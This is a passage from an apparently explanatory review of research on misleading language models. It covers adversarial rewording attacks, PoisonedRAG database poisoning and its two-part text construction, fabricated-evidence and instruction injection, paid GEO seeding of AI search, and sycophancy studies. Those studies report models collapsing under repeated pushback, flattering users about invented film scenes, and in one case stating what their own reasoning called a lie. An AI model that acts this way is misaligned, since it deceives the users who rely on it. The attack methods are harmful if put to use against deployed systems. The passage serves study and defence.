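GPT-5-mini's faithfulness on FaithEval fell from 72% to 22%. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of up to 50%, meaning 50 percentage points. The attack reversed about 70% of the answers that had been faithful. GPT-5-chat lost 54 points on the same dataset. Larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, but all the models tested were fairly small or built for speed. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

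### Failures that aren't falsehoods

FaithEval's texts are deliberately false, to test whether a model will follow a document that contradicts common knowledge, so an unfaithful answer can be true. According to one text, the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils is not infectious. MiniMax M2.1 repeats this when asked the original question. After a PAIR attack, it correctly answers that the disease is a contagious cancer, and the attack counts as a success even though it made the answer true.

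Four of the five closed models had their largest drops on FaithEval, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how often rewording produces false answers. On the other two datasets, which are better guides, SECA lowered the Google and OpenAI models' scores by 10 to 26 points and MiniMax's by 40 to 52.

Even these losses include answers that make no false claim about the world. GCG, AutoDAN and grey-box SECA all steer the model towards the phrase "Unable to answer". A model that says this when the document contains the answer has failed to use the evidence and, at most, has said something false about the document.

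Sharma and colleagues used another model to classify the failures. Abstentions, which include hedging and refusing to answer, made up 56% of failures under grey-box SECA, 46% under AutoDAN and 40% under GCG. The black-box attacks don't target any particular phrase, but about 23% of their failures were abstentions. If that share applied equally everywhere, excluding abstentions would reduce GPT-5-mini's loss on general topics from 24 points to about 19.

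Reasoning errors were the most common failures in the black-box attacks, at 29% to 36%, while unsupported or invented content appeared in 11% to 20%. At least 19% of the failures under black-box SECA didn't fit any of the five categories. Some may have been minor. In one published example, GPT-5-nano correctly lists three subsidiaries but leaves out two others it had named before.

### How reliable are the judges?

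All these results depend on language models to judge whether the questions are equivalent and whether the answers are hallucinated. Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for both, and had two people check 150 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with each person on hallucination was good, at 0.80 and 0.86. On equivalence it was lower, at 0.68 and 0.64, but the two people's agreement with each other was about the same (0.63), so the lower figures aren't entirely due to errors by the model.

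For an attack, a judge's most important errors are the rewordings it wrongly accepts. The two people rejected 18% and 11% of the rewordings that Gemini accepted. SECA's original checker was worse. Liang and colleagues' two annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the rewordings it accepted. Liang and colleagues report almost no equivalence errors in SECA's final prompts, but they measured this with the same checker that had already filtered the prompts, so it isn't independent evidence.

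Searching for successful attacks probably makes the problem worse. The easiest way to change a model's answer is to change what the question asks, so an attacker who keeps only the rewordings that change the answer will collect a disproportionate number of the judge's mistakes. A side experiment with GCG shows how strong this effect is. At the strictest similarity setting, the attack initially seemed to succeed on 80% of questions for Gemma 3 1B and 83% for Llama 3.2 1B, but only 20% and 17% after the equivalence check.

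Some rewordings did change the question's meaning. In one, a question about the initial suspected cause of an earthquake in South Korea became a question about the leading theory. According to the supplied text, investigators first suspected one fault and later disagreed about the cause, so the two questions have different answers. MiniMax replied that it couldn't answer the second question, which is fairly reasonable.

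### From the worst wording to ordinary ones

A model can look much less accurate when an attacker searches for the worst wording of a question than when it gets the first wording that occurs to a user, which is what most users type. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scores 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gets 38.2% of the problems right under every wording tested, and 99.2% right under at least one. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the average gap between these two measures was 74.7 percentage points. The gap depends partly on how many wordings are tried, since each extra one gives the model another chance to fail.

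Ordinary paraphrases have a much smaller effect on average. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that weren't selected for causing errors. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, although the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. Paraphrases corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones, so the changes partly cancelled out. An attack study that starts only with correct answers can't detect these corrections.

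Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of these paraphrases were equivalent to the originals. Faghih and colleagues checked equivalence with GPT-4.1 Mini, the same model SECA used, but added a second filter. The higher agreement fits the idea that searching for failures turns up cases the judge model gets wrong.

Ordinary rewording can also make systems that retrieve documents less accurate. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), human rewrites and spelling errors lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B by much more than it varied between repeated runs. So the effect that Sharma and colleagues found also occurs without their search, though the search may exaggerate it.

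In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors, then tested it on questions that the target model had answered correctly. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions wrong, depending on the dataset and the size of the paraphraser. When they counted a question as failed if any of five paraphrases caused an error, the range was 12% to 26%. For Qwen 2.5 3B, which had provided the feedback during training, the ranges were 30% to 48% with one paraphrase and 71% to 87% with five.

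GPT-5's errors were also concentrated on certain questions. If every question were equally vulnerable and each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, at least one of five would succeed on 41% of questions:

1 − (1 − 0.099)⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The actual figure was 26%, so some questions must be much easier to disrupt than others, probably because the model knows their answers less well. This fits the capability view, as does the large difference between GPT-5 and the small models.

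A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes has no firm belief to misreport, so its failure is closer to ignorance than to dishonesty. If a model answers the honey question correctly in a dozen ordinary wordings, it probably does have a firm belief, and rewording alone is less likely to make it say "yes". An attacker would probably have to add something to the question, such as a false reason to think honey is safe.

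## What happens when the input contains a planted falsehood?

A planted falsehood can be in the question itself, like the claim about pasteurised honey, or in other material the model reads, such as a web page or a message that someone alters on its way to the model. Models often accept false claims in both cases. The success rates are hard to compare because some researchers count a success only when the model gives a false answer, while others count one whenever the model leaves the claim uncorrected.

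Accepting a claim isn't obviously a mistake, either. A model that rejected everything it hadn't learned in training couldn't report the news. The experiments therefore need to distinguish models that attackers have deceived from models that have updated reasonably on what they read, and most do this poorly.

### False claims in the question

*Battling Misinformation* (Sakib, Das and Ahmed, 2025) tested eight open models with 3.8 to 16 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a false claim and then asked a related question. One prompt asserted that the sun rises in the west and asked for the approximate time from sunrise to sunset. GPT-4o graded the responses, counting an attack as successful if the model answered without correcting the claim. The prompts presented the claim as common knowledge or as the user's opinion, and for two models also as a guess.

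| Model | Common knowledge | Opinion | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 | 23% | 19% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 | 34% | 26% | – |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 48% | 39% | – |
| Phi 3 | 53% | 92% | 94% |
| LLaVA | 67% | 49% | – |
| MistralLite | 70% | 63% | – |
| Falcon | 74% | 64% | – |

For six of the models, the attack worked less well when the user sounded less sure. Sakib and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, since a model that tends to defer to users may defer most to confident ones. But if people who sound certain are right more often, a confident claim is slightly better evidence, so a model that responds reasonably to evidence could show the same pattern.

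LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3 showed the opposite trend. LLaMA 3.1's change is small. The percentages imply a test set of about 209 prompts, so its failures rose from 10 to 16, then 21. Phi 3's failures nearly doubled, which is too large a change to dismiss. Perhaps Phi 3 treats a hedged claim as an opinion that needs no correction, but the experiment can't confirm this.

These figures probably overstate how often the models were deceived. A model that answers the sunrise question by saying that day length varies with the seasons is truthful, but it fails for not mentioning the west. Several of the most successful claims were also nearly true or disputed. None of the eight models challenged the claim that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome, although it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. Seven accepted that the Amazon is the world's longest river, a claim that Sakib and colleagues acknowledge appears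 in many sources. The scoring also doesn't establish whether each model had the correct information beforehand, so some failures may be due to ignorance.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) used the same format for subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. It had 200 prompts about health and 100 each about finance and law, half of them basic and half advanced, and presented every false claim as common knowledge. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply would make it clear to a reader that the claim was false. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 90% to 95% of the replies the reviewers checked.

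Many replies were unusable because the model returned nothing, repeated the prompt or printed stray formatting. Szelestey and colleagues therefore scored the models twice, first counting unusable replies as failures and then excluding every prompt on which any model had produced one.

| Model | Claims corrected, all prompts | Claims corrected, after dropping prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 69.3% | 85.5% |
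| Qwen3 30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |

Larger models did not always do better. Within the Qwen family, the largest model was best only after filtering. The larger GPT-OSS model has six times as many parameters as the smaller one but did only slightly better, and after filtering both did worse than the smallest Qwen model. Szelestey and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than size. This fits poorly with a simple version of the capability view, although GPT-5, the most capable model tested, was far ahead on the full set of prompts.

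The filtered scores need some caution. They match whole-number counts out of about 225 prompts, so the filter probably removed more than 40% of the test. The removals weren't random, because unusable replies were common on police powers, pregnancy and mental health, where Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms interfered. If so, safety training or filtering sometimes stopped a model from correcting a dangerous mistake.

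On health, GPT-5 corrected 90% of the basic claims and 87% of the advanced ones, while Qwen3 4B corrected 64% and 48%, so a parent relying on the small model would often get no warning. But the test has the same weakness as the sunrise question. All six models failed a prompt that misdescribes one financial ratio and then asks about another, though a model could answer that question perfectly without mentioning the error.

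Szelestey and colleagues also checked whether a false claim makes the rest of a long answer less accurate. They asked Qwen3 30B each question with and without the claim, split its answers into separate facts and had another model check each fact by searching the web. They found no significant effect overall. The average answer contained 7.70 correct facts with the false claim and 7.65 without it. The average fell from 9.28 to 8.48 for health answers and rose by almost one for law answers, possibly because the false claims in the law questions led to longer replies.

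This suggests that a model can leave a false claim uncorrected without the claim distorting much else in its answer. But the measure weights every fact equally, so an answer about weaning that gives eight sound pieces of advice and also recommends adding honey would score nearly as well as one that leaves out the honey.

### False claims added on the way to the model

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who intercepts an honest question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They took 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge datasets and tested each of seven models only on the questions it had answered correctly without interference.

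The attacker added one of three things: a false sentence that suggested a wrong answer, a sentence taken from an unrelated question, or an instruction to answer wrongly. One false sentence credited Marie Curie with Barbara McClintock's Nobel Prize. False sentences caused errors on 42.9% of questions on average, unrelated sentences on 26.3% and instructions on 55.3%. Errors after an instruction reflect instruction-following more than acceptance of a false claim. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 14.7% with an instruction, but only to about 70% with a false sentence.

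The unrelated sentences serve as a control, showing how many errors come from adding any text at all. Averaged over the datasets, the small Phi-3.5-mini got 70% of questions wrong after a relevant falsehood and 30% wrong after an unrelated sentence, so the content of the falsehood clearly mattered. LLaMA 3 8B made more errors after unrelated sentences (34%) than after relevant falsehoods (24%). For GPT-4o, both figures were about 17%, which may partly reflect questions that it had only just got right the first time. There is little sign that the content of the planted claims affected GPT-4o's answers, which supports the capability view better than the results on model size in AdversaRiskQA do.

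Fastowski and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. On one dataset, Phi-3.5-mini's average entropy was 0.26 normally, 0.64 after an instruction to answer wrongly and 0.23 after a false sentence. The false sentence also lowered entropy slightly on the other two datasets. We would expect this if a planted claim changes what the model believes (B), while an instruction changes only what it says (S). The evidence is indirect, because an instruction to answer wrongly also leaves the model many wrong answers to choose from, which could itself raise entropy.

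Instructions were also easier to detect than false sentences. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise attacked answers from the model's uncertainty. The classifiers averaged 94.8% for instructions and 86.7% for false sentences, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Uncertainty is a weaker sign of an attack when the model treats the falsehood as true.

### False documents in a database

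A retrieval system adds another step, because the attacker first has to get the falsehood in front of the model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who can add texts to a database but can't change the model or the user's question. For each target question Qᵢ, the attacker picks a wrong answer Rᵢ. If D is the original database, Γ the set of planted texts and E the texts that the system retrieves, the attacker tries to maximise the share of M questions that get the chosen answer:

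(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ].

The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this. A planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. They write a separate part of each text to meet each condition, then join the two parts.

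PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, aiming to make models that retrieve from them give an answer the attacker chose. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of 100 questions from each of three datasets. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 97%, 93% and 92%. Without an attack, PaLM 2 had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, so some of the successes replaced one wrong answer with another. The automatic scoring counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success. When people checked the replies on one dataset, GPT-4's figure fell from 97% to 92%.

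These high rates are weaker evidence than they seem that models are easily misled, because the model usually had no honest source to compare with the planted texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question and the attacker had planted five, so on the first dataset 96% of the texts the model read were the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

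Zou and colleagues also tried planting the false claims without the part that helps the system find them. On the first dataset, planted texts then made up about half of what the model read, and the attack still succeeded on 69% of questions. When the retrieved texts contained no false claim, the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The model was clearly relying on the false claims, even though it often had other texts to read.

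One planted text says that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. A model can't rule this out if its training ended before the supposed announcement, and people add search to chatbots so that the chatbots can report such changes. The honey question is different because no recent event could have made botulism spores harmless to infants.

### Fabricated evidence

An attacker can also fabricate evidence for the false claim. In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues used a small language model to rewrite misleading statements with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative wording, then inserted the results into the target model's input. The 729 statements covered stereotypes, psychological manipulation and medical, political and brand misinformation. GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply supported the statement, from 1 (contradiction)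 to 10 (full agreement).

On direct questions about the medical statements, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 2.6 to 9.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 2.1 to 8.9 and DeepSeek-V3's from 3.1 to 9.1. Newer models did only somewhat better. In a sample of 33 statements from all the categories, GPT-5.4's replies were rated at least 8 on 27 statements and Claude 4.7 Opus's on 28. Separate classifiers screen both models' inputs, and Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the resistance came from inputs the classifiers had blocked, while the models still endorsed the statements when inputs got through.

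Besides fabricated evidence, the inserted text included an instruction to adopt the statement and argue for it whenever a question was relevant. When Yang and colleagues removed that instruction or supplied the evidence as ordinary context, the attack was weaker, and the models tended to quote the material instead of endorsing it. The high ratings therefore reflect both the evidence and the instruction, and we can't tell how many replies the evidence alone would have changed.

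The comparison with PoisonedRAG shows the effect of the evidence more clearly, because both kinds of text were given with the same instruction. On brand misinformation, PoisonedRAG's plain false texts scored 8.2 and the fabricated evidence scored 9.5. On medical misinformation, the scores were 3.9 and 9.0. Compared with plain false texts, fabricated evidence increased the models' endorsement of false medical claims much more than their endorsement of false claims about products.

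Replies based on the two kinds of text also read differently. In a sample of 20 topics for each method, 70% of replies to PoisonedRAG texts attributed the claim to an outside source and 55% added a caveat. Of the replies to fabricated evidence, 5% attributed the claim, 10% added a caveat, and 65% contained new arguments for it. A parent could notice that a chatbot is quoting a honey seller, but would be much less likely to notice if the chatbot made the seller's case in its own words.

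Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these results well. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge 100 replies that GPT-4o gave under attack, it flagged 93% as unsafe, compared with 11% of GPT-4o's normal replies. Unsafe replies aren't necessarily false, but a model that can recognise such material when checking an answer may still produce it when writing one.

### Planted pages on the live web

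People already plant pages to change what chatbots say. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, changed ChatGPT's answers with a post on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard a single blog post could change chatbots' answers and wanted to test whether it was that easy.

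The commercial version is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), and much of it is ordinary marketing. In March 2026, an exposé in China revealed that some firms were using it to feed chatbots invented reviews and experts. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, describes how chatbots came to recommend a smart wristband that didn't exist, and how promoters presented invented experts as doctors at leading hospitals. Three months after the exposé, the newspaper's reporters found that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made it better known. *GEOHunter* (2026) traces the articles of one organised network into chatbots' answers. It points out that such operators don't need their own websites because they can post on platforms that search systems already trust.

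*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily ten AI search services cite planted content. The researchers published articles on sites that the services often cite, and included distinctive phrases so they could tell if an answer reused the content. Within a week, eight of the ten services had cited an article about a made-up concept. The researchers also paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one service cited the planted content within an hour.

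The attack was much harder on a topic that people had already discussed widely online. Once a service had first cited an article about the made-up concept, 63% of its later answers cited the articles and 32% repeated their distinctive phrases. For an opinion on a widely discussed topic, the figures were 19% and 3.5%. Services also didn't always use the pages they cited. Perplexity cited the articles on the made-up concept in 37% of its later answers without repeating any of their distinctive phrases.

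In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied topics with little or no reliable coverage, which they call data voids. Their example is a parent who asks whether an obscure supplement is safe for a child, when the only pages about it come from the seller. They created 56 such topics, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

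The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses, usually as a citation. Pages on new websites that the researchers hadn't submitted to Google never appeared, while pages on an established site appeared in 38% to 78% of responses, depending on the model. Sceptical phrasing barely helped, and the page still appeared in 27% to 30% of responses. Questions about breaking news were the most likely to bring up the planted page, and questions that presupposed a conspiracy were the least likely.

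Not all of these responses misled the user, since a chatbot can cite the page and appropriately warn that nothing else supports it. Guerra and colleagues found such warnings or other hedging for 26.8% of the content that the models cited or used. By that count, about 22% of all 504 responses passed on planted content without a warning or other hedging.

These field studies mostly involve subjects the model has no prior knowledge of. When asked a plain question about one, the best it could do is say that it can't find reliable information. The honey seller from earlier would face a harder task, because the planted article would compete with health agencies' pages and with what the model learned in training. The results on widely discussed topics suggest that this competition matters, though they concern opinions rather than medical facts.

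Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). As the title suggests, such manipulation is hard to stop at its source.

### When should a model change its answer?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far new evidence should move a belief. Let H be the claim that honey is safe for a six-month-old, and let E be the fact that a page makes this claim. Then:

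P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The first bracket is the odds the model gave the claim before it read the page. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the page would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A honey seller might well publish the claim whether or not it is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the page should barely change the odds.

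Suppose instead that the page really comes from a national health agency, which would be 1,000 times more likely to publish the claim if it were true than if it were false. A model that gave the claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true should then raise that to about 1 in 11. It should still answer "no", but mention that the agency disagrees. Now suppose the model gives a 10% chance that a company has changed its chief executive since training ended. A news report with a likelihood ratio of only 100 should raise this to 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model can reasonably accept a surprising appointment from a weaker source than it would need for a surprising claim about infant botulism.

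The rule also explains why attackers plant many pages. Five independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, have a combined ratio of 100,000, which would raise the probability of the honey claim from 1 in 10,000 to about 91%. If one person wrote all five, they should count as roughly one source and raise it only to about 1 in 1,000. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Beijing Youth Daily that models can mistake a claim for a consensus if it is repeated often, is neatly formatted and appears to come from many sources. Attackers who invent statistics and citations exploit a similar mistake, because statistics and citations are evidence only to the extent that they are hard to fake.

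A model often can't tell who wrote a text, but it can report where a claim came from and say that the claim conflicts with what it knows or that nothing else supports it. If a parent asks whether a baby can eat pasteurised honey, the model can say that one website calls it safe but health agencies advise against any honey before the first birthday. The parent then has both the right answer and a reason to distrust the website. Whether the model flags the conflict is therefore a good test of whether an attacker has deceived it, as long as the model also gives the right answer when it knows it.

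None of the studies fully separates deception from reasonable updating:

| Study | Did the model know better? | Reason to trust the claim | Does a warning count in the model's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | Not established | The user's word | Yes, if it corrects the claim |
| Szelestey and colleagues | Not established | The user's word | Yes, if it corrects the claim |
| Fastowski and colleagues | Yes | One unsourced sentence | Only if the right answer appears |
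| Zou and colleagues | For most questions | The system retrieved it | No, if the reply contains the false answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Usually, judging by normal replies | Invented evidence, plus an instruction | Partly |
| Guerra and colleagues | No, the topics were made up | One web page | Counted separately |

Fastowski and colleagues came closest to a fair test of deception. Their models had already given the right answer, and a single unsourced sentence is a poor reason to abandon it. PoisonedRAG is a less fair test, because its models read several apparently separate documents that agreed with each other, and some of the claims were about things that could have changed.

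Benchmarks can even require opposite behaviour. FaithEval, used in the experiments on rewording, gives a model credit for repeating what a deliberately false document says, while PoisonedRAG counts this as a successful attack. The right behaviour depends on whether the user asked what the document says or what is true, which is often unclear when a question comes with a document attached.

All these attack studies also plant claims meant to be false, so a model could score well by rejecting every claim in its input. A fairer test would mix in surprising but true claims, such as a real change of chief executive, and attribute them to sources of varying reliability. A model would then lose marks for rejecting true claims as well as for accepting false ones.

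## How does pressure from the user move a model off a correct answer?

Models often give way when a user simply disagrees without offering new evidence, as a parent might after being told that honey is unsafe for babies. In one set of 2026 tests, simulated users who argued for up to 25 turns got four commercial models to endorse between about two-thirds and nearly all of the false claims the models had first corrected.

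Weaker cues, such as the user mentioning an opinion once, also work. Their effect is harder to measure, because a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer might have given that answer anyway.

### How much of the agreement does the user cause?

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, measure the user's effect with the biased reasoning rate (BRR). They ask each question with and without a cue, which is a piece of text that promotes a particular wrong answer, and subtract:

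BRR = P(user's wrong answer | question with cue) − P(user's wrong answer | question without cue).

Despite its name, the BRR depends only on the model's final answers, not on its reasoning. Suppose three models take a test of four-option questions about feeding babies, and the user suggests a wrong option each time:

| Model | Picks the user's answer with the cue | Picks it without the cue | BRR |
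|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Poorly informed model | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Well-informed model | 24% | 2% | 22 points |

The raw rate of agreement overstates the user's effect on all three models. It makes the random guesser look slightly more sycophantic than the well-informed model, although the guesser ignores the user. It also ranks the well-informed and poorly informed models in the wrong order, because the poorly informed one often makes the same mistakes as the user without the user's influence.

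The BRR is a net figure, so it would be zero if a cue moved a model toward the user's answer on ten questions and away from it on ten others. It also rises when a model swaps one wrong answer for another, even though the cue hasn't moved the model off a correct answer.

Tests of user pressure in conversation need a similar correction, for answers that change without any pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same question and answer with and without a line of pushback from the user, then asked the model to answer again. On the longer problems in an arithmetic task, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without pushback. Counting every changed answer as sycophancy would wrongly attribute these changes to the user.

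### A stated opinion

The simplest form of pressure is a wrong opinion stated without an argument. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include some errors that the models would have made without hearing the opinion.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models more than 42,000 short factual questions, posing each one alone, with a correct user opinion, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, as expected under the capability view.

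The wording of the opinion mattered a good deal. Accuracy fell from 57% to 28% when the user presented the wrong answer as a view they shared with the model. The next largest drop was 16 points, when the prompt attributed the answer to an expert. An unsure user had the least influence. But the shared-view prompt stated what "we" think and then asked what "we" think, so a model that repeated the wrong answer may just have answered the question literally. The 29-point drop therefore probably overstates how much a sense of shared opinion affects models.

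A user who responds to a model's answer with a different one is both disagreeing and suggesting an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the two separately, using mostly small open models, and found that the models followed whichever answer the user named, true or false. Telling a model it was wrong without naming another answer made correct answers unstable but fixed almost no errors. For example, of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, asking several more times fixed two, while stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A model that ignored users' suggestions would therefore lose a useful source of corrections.

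How readily a model gives way to a user's opinion may not predict how readily it gives way to a bare objection. Huang and Zhang tested this on 240 moral dilemmas, measuring changes of verdict rather than correctness. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild objection added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the objection 22. Across ten models, the rankings by susceptibility to opinions and to objections had an average correlation of −0.01, so a single sycophancy score can be quite misleading.

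Pushback can also make a model more accurate. On the arithmetic task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation and abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones, by 51 points when the user stated an opposing opinion. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Counting only changed answers would make the two models appear to have the same fault.

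### A claim of expertise

Studies disagree on whether models yield more to a user who claims expertise, such as a parent who claims to be a paediatrician. *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that the user's stated level of expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% for any model. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy differed by no more than two points between users who claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none. However, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models generally yield more to a self-described expert. With GPT-5.4, the claim made little difference when the model's confidence in its answer was high, but more when it was low.

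*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the weak results. It argues that earlier researchers described users' competence instead of giving them a recognised professional role. It also argues that they had users vouch for themselves, which anyone can do. The paper's own prompts attribute the wrong answer to a third party with relevant credentials, such as a board-certified physician for a medical question.

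Attributing a wrong answer to an outside authority can make a model abandon a correct one. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a user who claimed to be an expert or to a "verified source". Citing the source overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most of them it had a larger effect than the user's claim. Neither cue made the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more likely to give the wrong answer.

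Models are right to discount a claim of expertise that they can't check. They can't check the label "verified" either, yet most of these models gave it far more weight. A user can therefore easily get around a model that has learned to resist personal opinions by adding that label to a claim.

### Repeated disagreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested mild disagreement by having the user express doubt after each answer and ask whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A model can admit a mistake without changing its answer, but the assistants they tested did sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence.

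Sustained pressure is much more effective. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who is certain of a false belief and never concedes. The simulated user answers each reply with a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacious argument and plain pushback. The conversation ends after 25 turns or when the target model "collapses", meaning it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. One test used 100 questions with false factual assumptions, and another used 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype.

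| Model | False facts: no correction in first reply | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | False facts: collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The collapse rates include the few questions where the model failed to correct the false assumption at the start. Leaving these out barely changes the result. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant model, gave way on 63 of the 98 false facts that it had first corrected. This is equivalent to a chance of about 4% of giving way to each of 24 challenges:

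1 − (35/98)^(1/24) ≈ 0.04.

Such a model would look fairly reliable in a test with only one or two challenges. However, these figures depend on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 5, which assessed the replies, including its own. Its verdicts matched a human's on 86% of a sample of 50 turns from the false-fact test.

Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before replying. In the false-fact conversations, the correct fact was still in the reasoning for 83% of collapses by Gemini and DeepSeek, and for half of those by Claude Sonnet 5 where reasoning was available. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called agreeing with the user a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. This suggests that many collapses change what the model says (S) and not what it believes (B). The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can mention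 a fact in its reasoning that it no longer accepts.

All four models resisted pressure to endorse stereotypes better than pressure to endorse false facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training, which penalises endorsing stereotypes but doesn't teach models to defend ordinary facts against a persistent user. If they are right, safety training helps only on the topics it covers. But the gap may also reflect difficulty, because a sweeping claim about a whole nationality is easy to reject, while some of the factual questions concern obscure details, such as how traffic lights detect cars.

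The model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user tried emotional appeals, the highest rate of any tactic, compared with 21.6% for plain pushback and 20.0% for fallacious logic. Since the simulated user chose its own tactics, it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering, so these figures don't prove that emotion caused the difference. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) provides some related evidence from debates, where models became more likely to adopt the user's side over ten turns of rebuttals, and more so when the rebuttals were full of personal language and experience.

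### Invented favourites and false consensus

A user can also put pressure on a model by being enthusiastic about something that isn't true. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, built a test called HAUNT around this, using 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each film or novel.
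2. The model judges whether each statement is true, without seeing the original labels.
3. A user tells the model that the two invented scenes are favourites and asks about them.

In the second step, the models usually identified their own falsehoods. In the third step, DeepSeek's reasoning model still went along with 64.6% of the invented film scenes and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%. These two often praised the user's choice and explained why the scene was so powerful. GPT-5 went along with 13.3% and Grok 4 with 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 was rarely misled.

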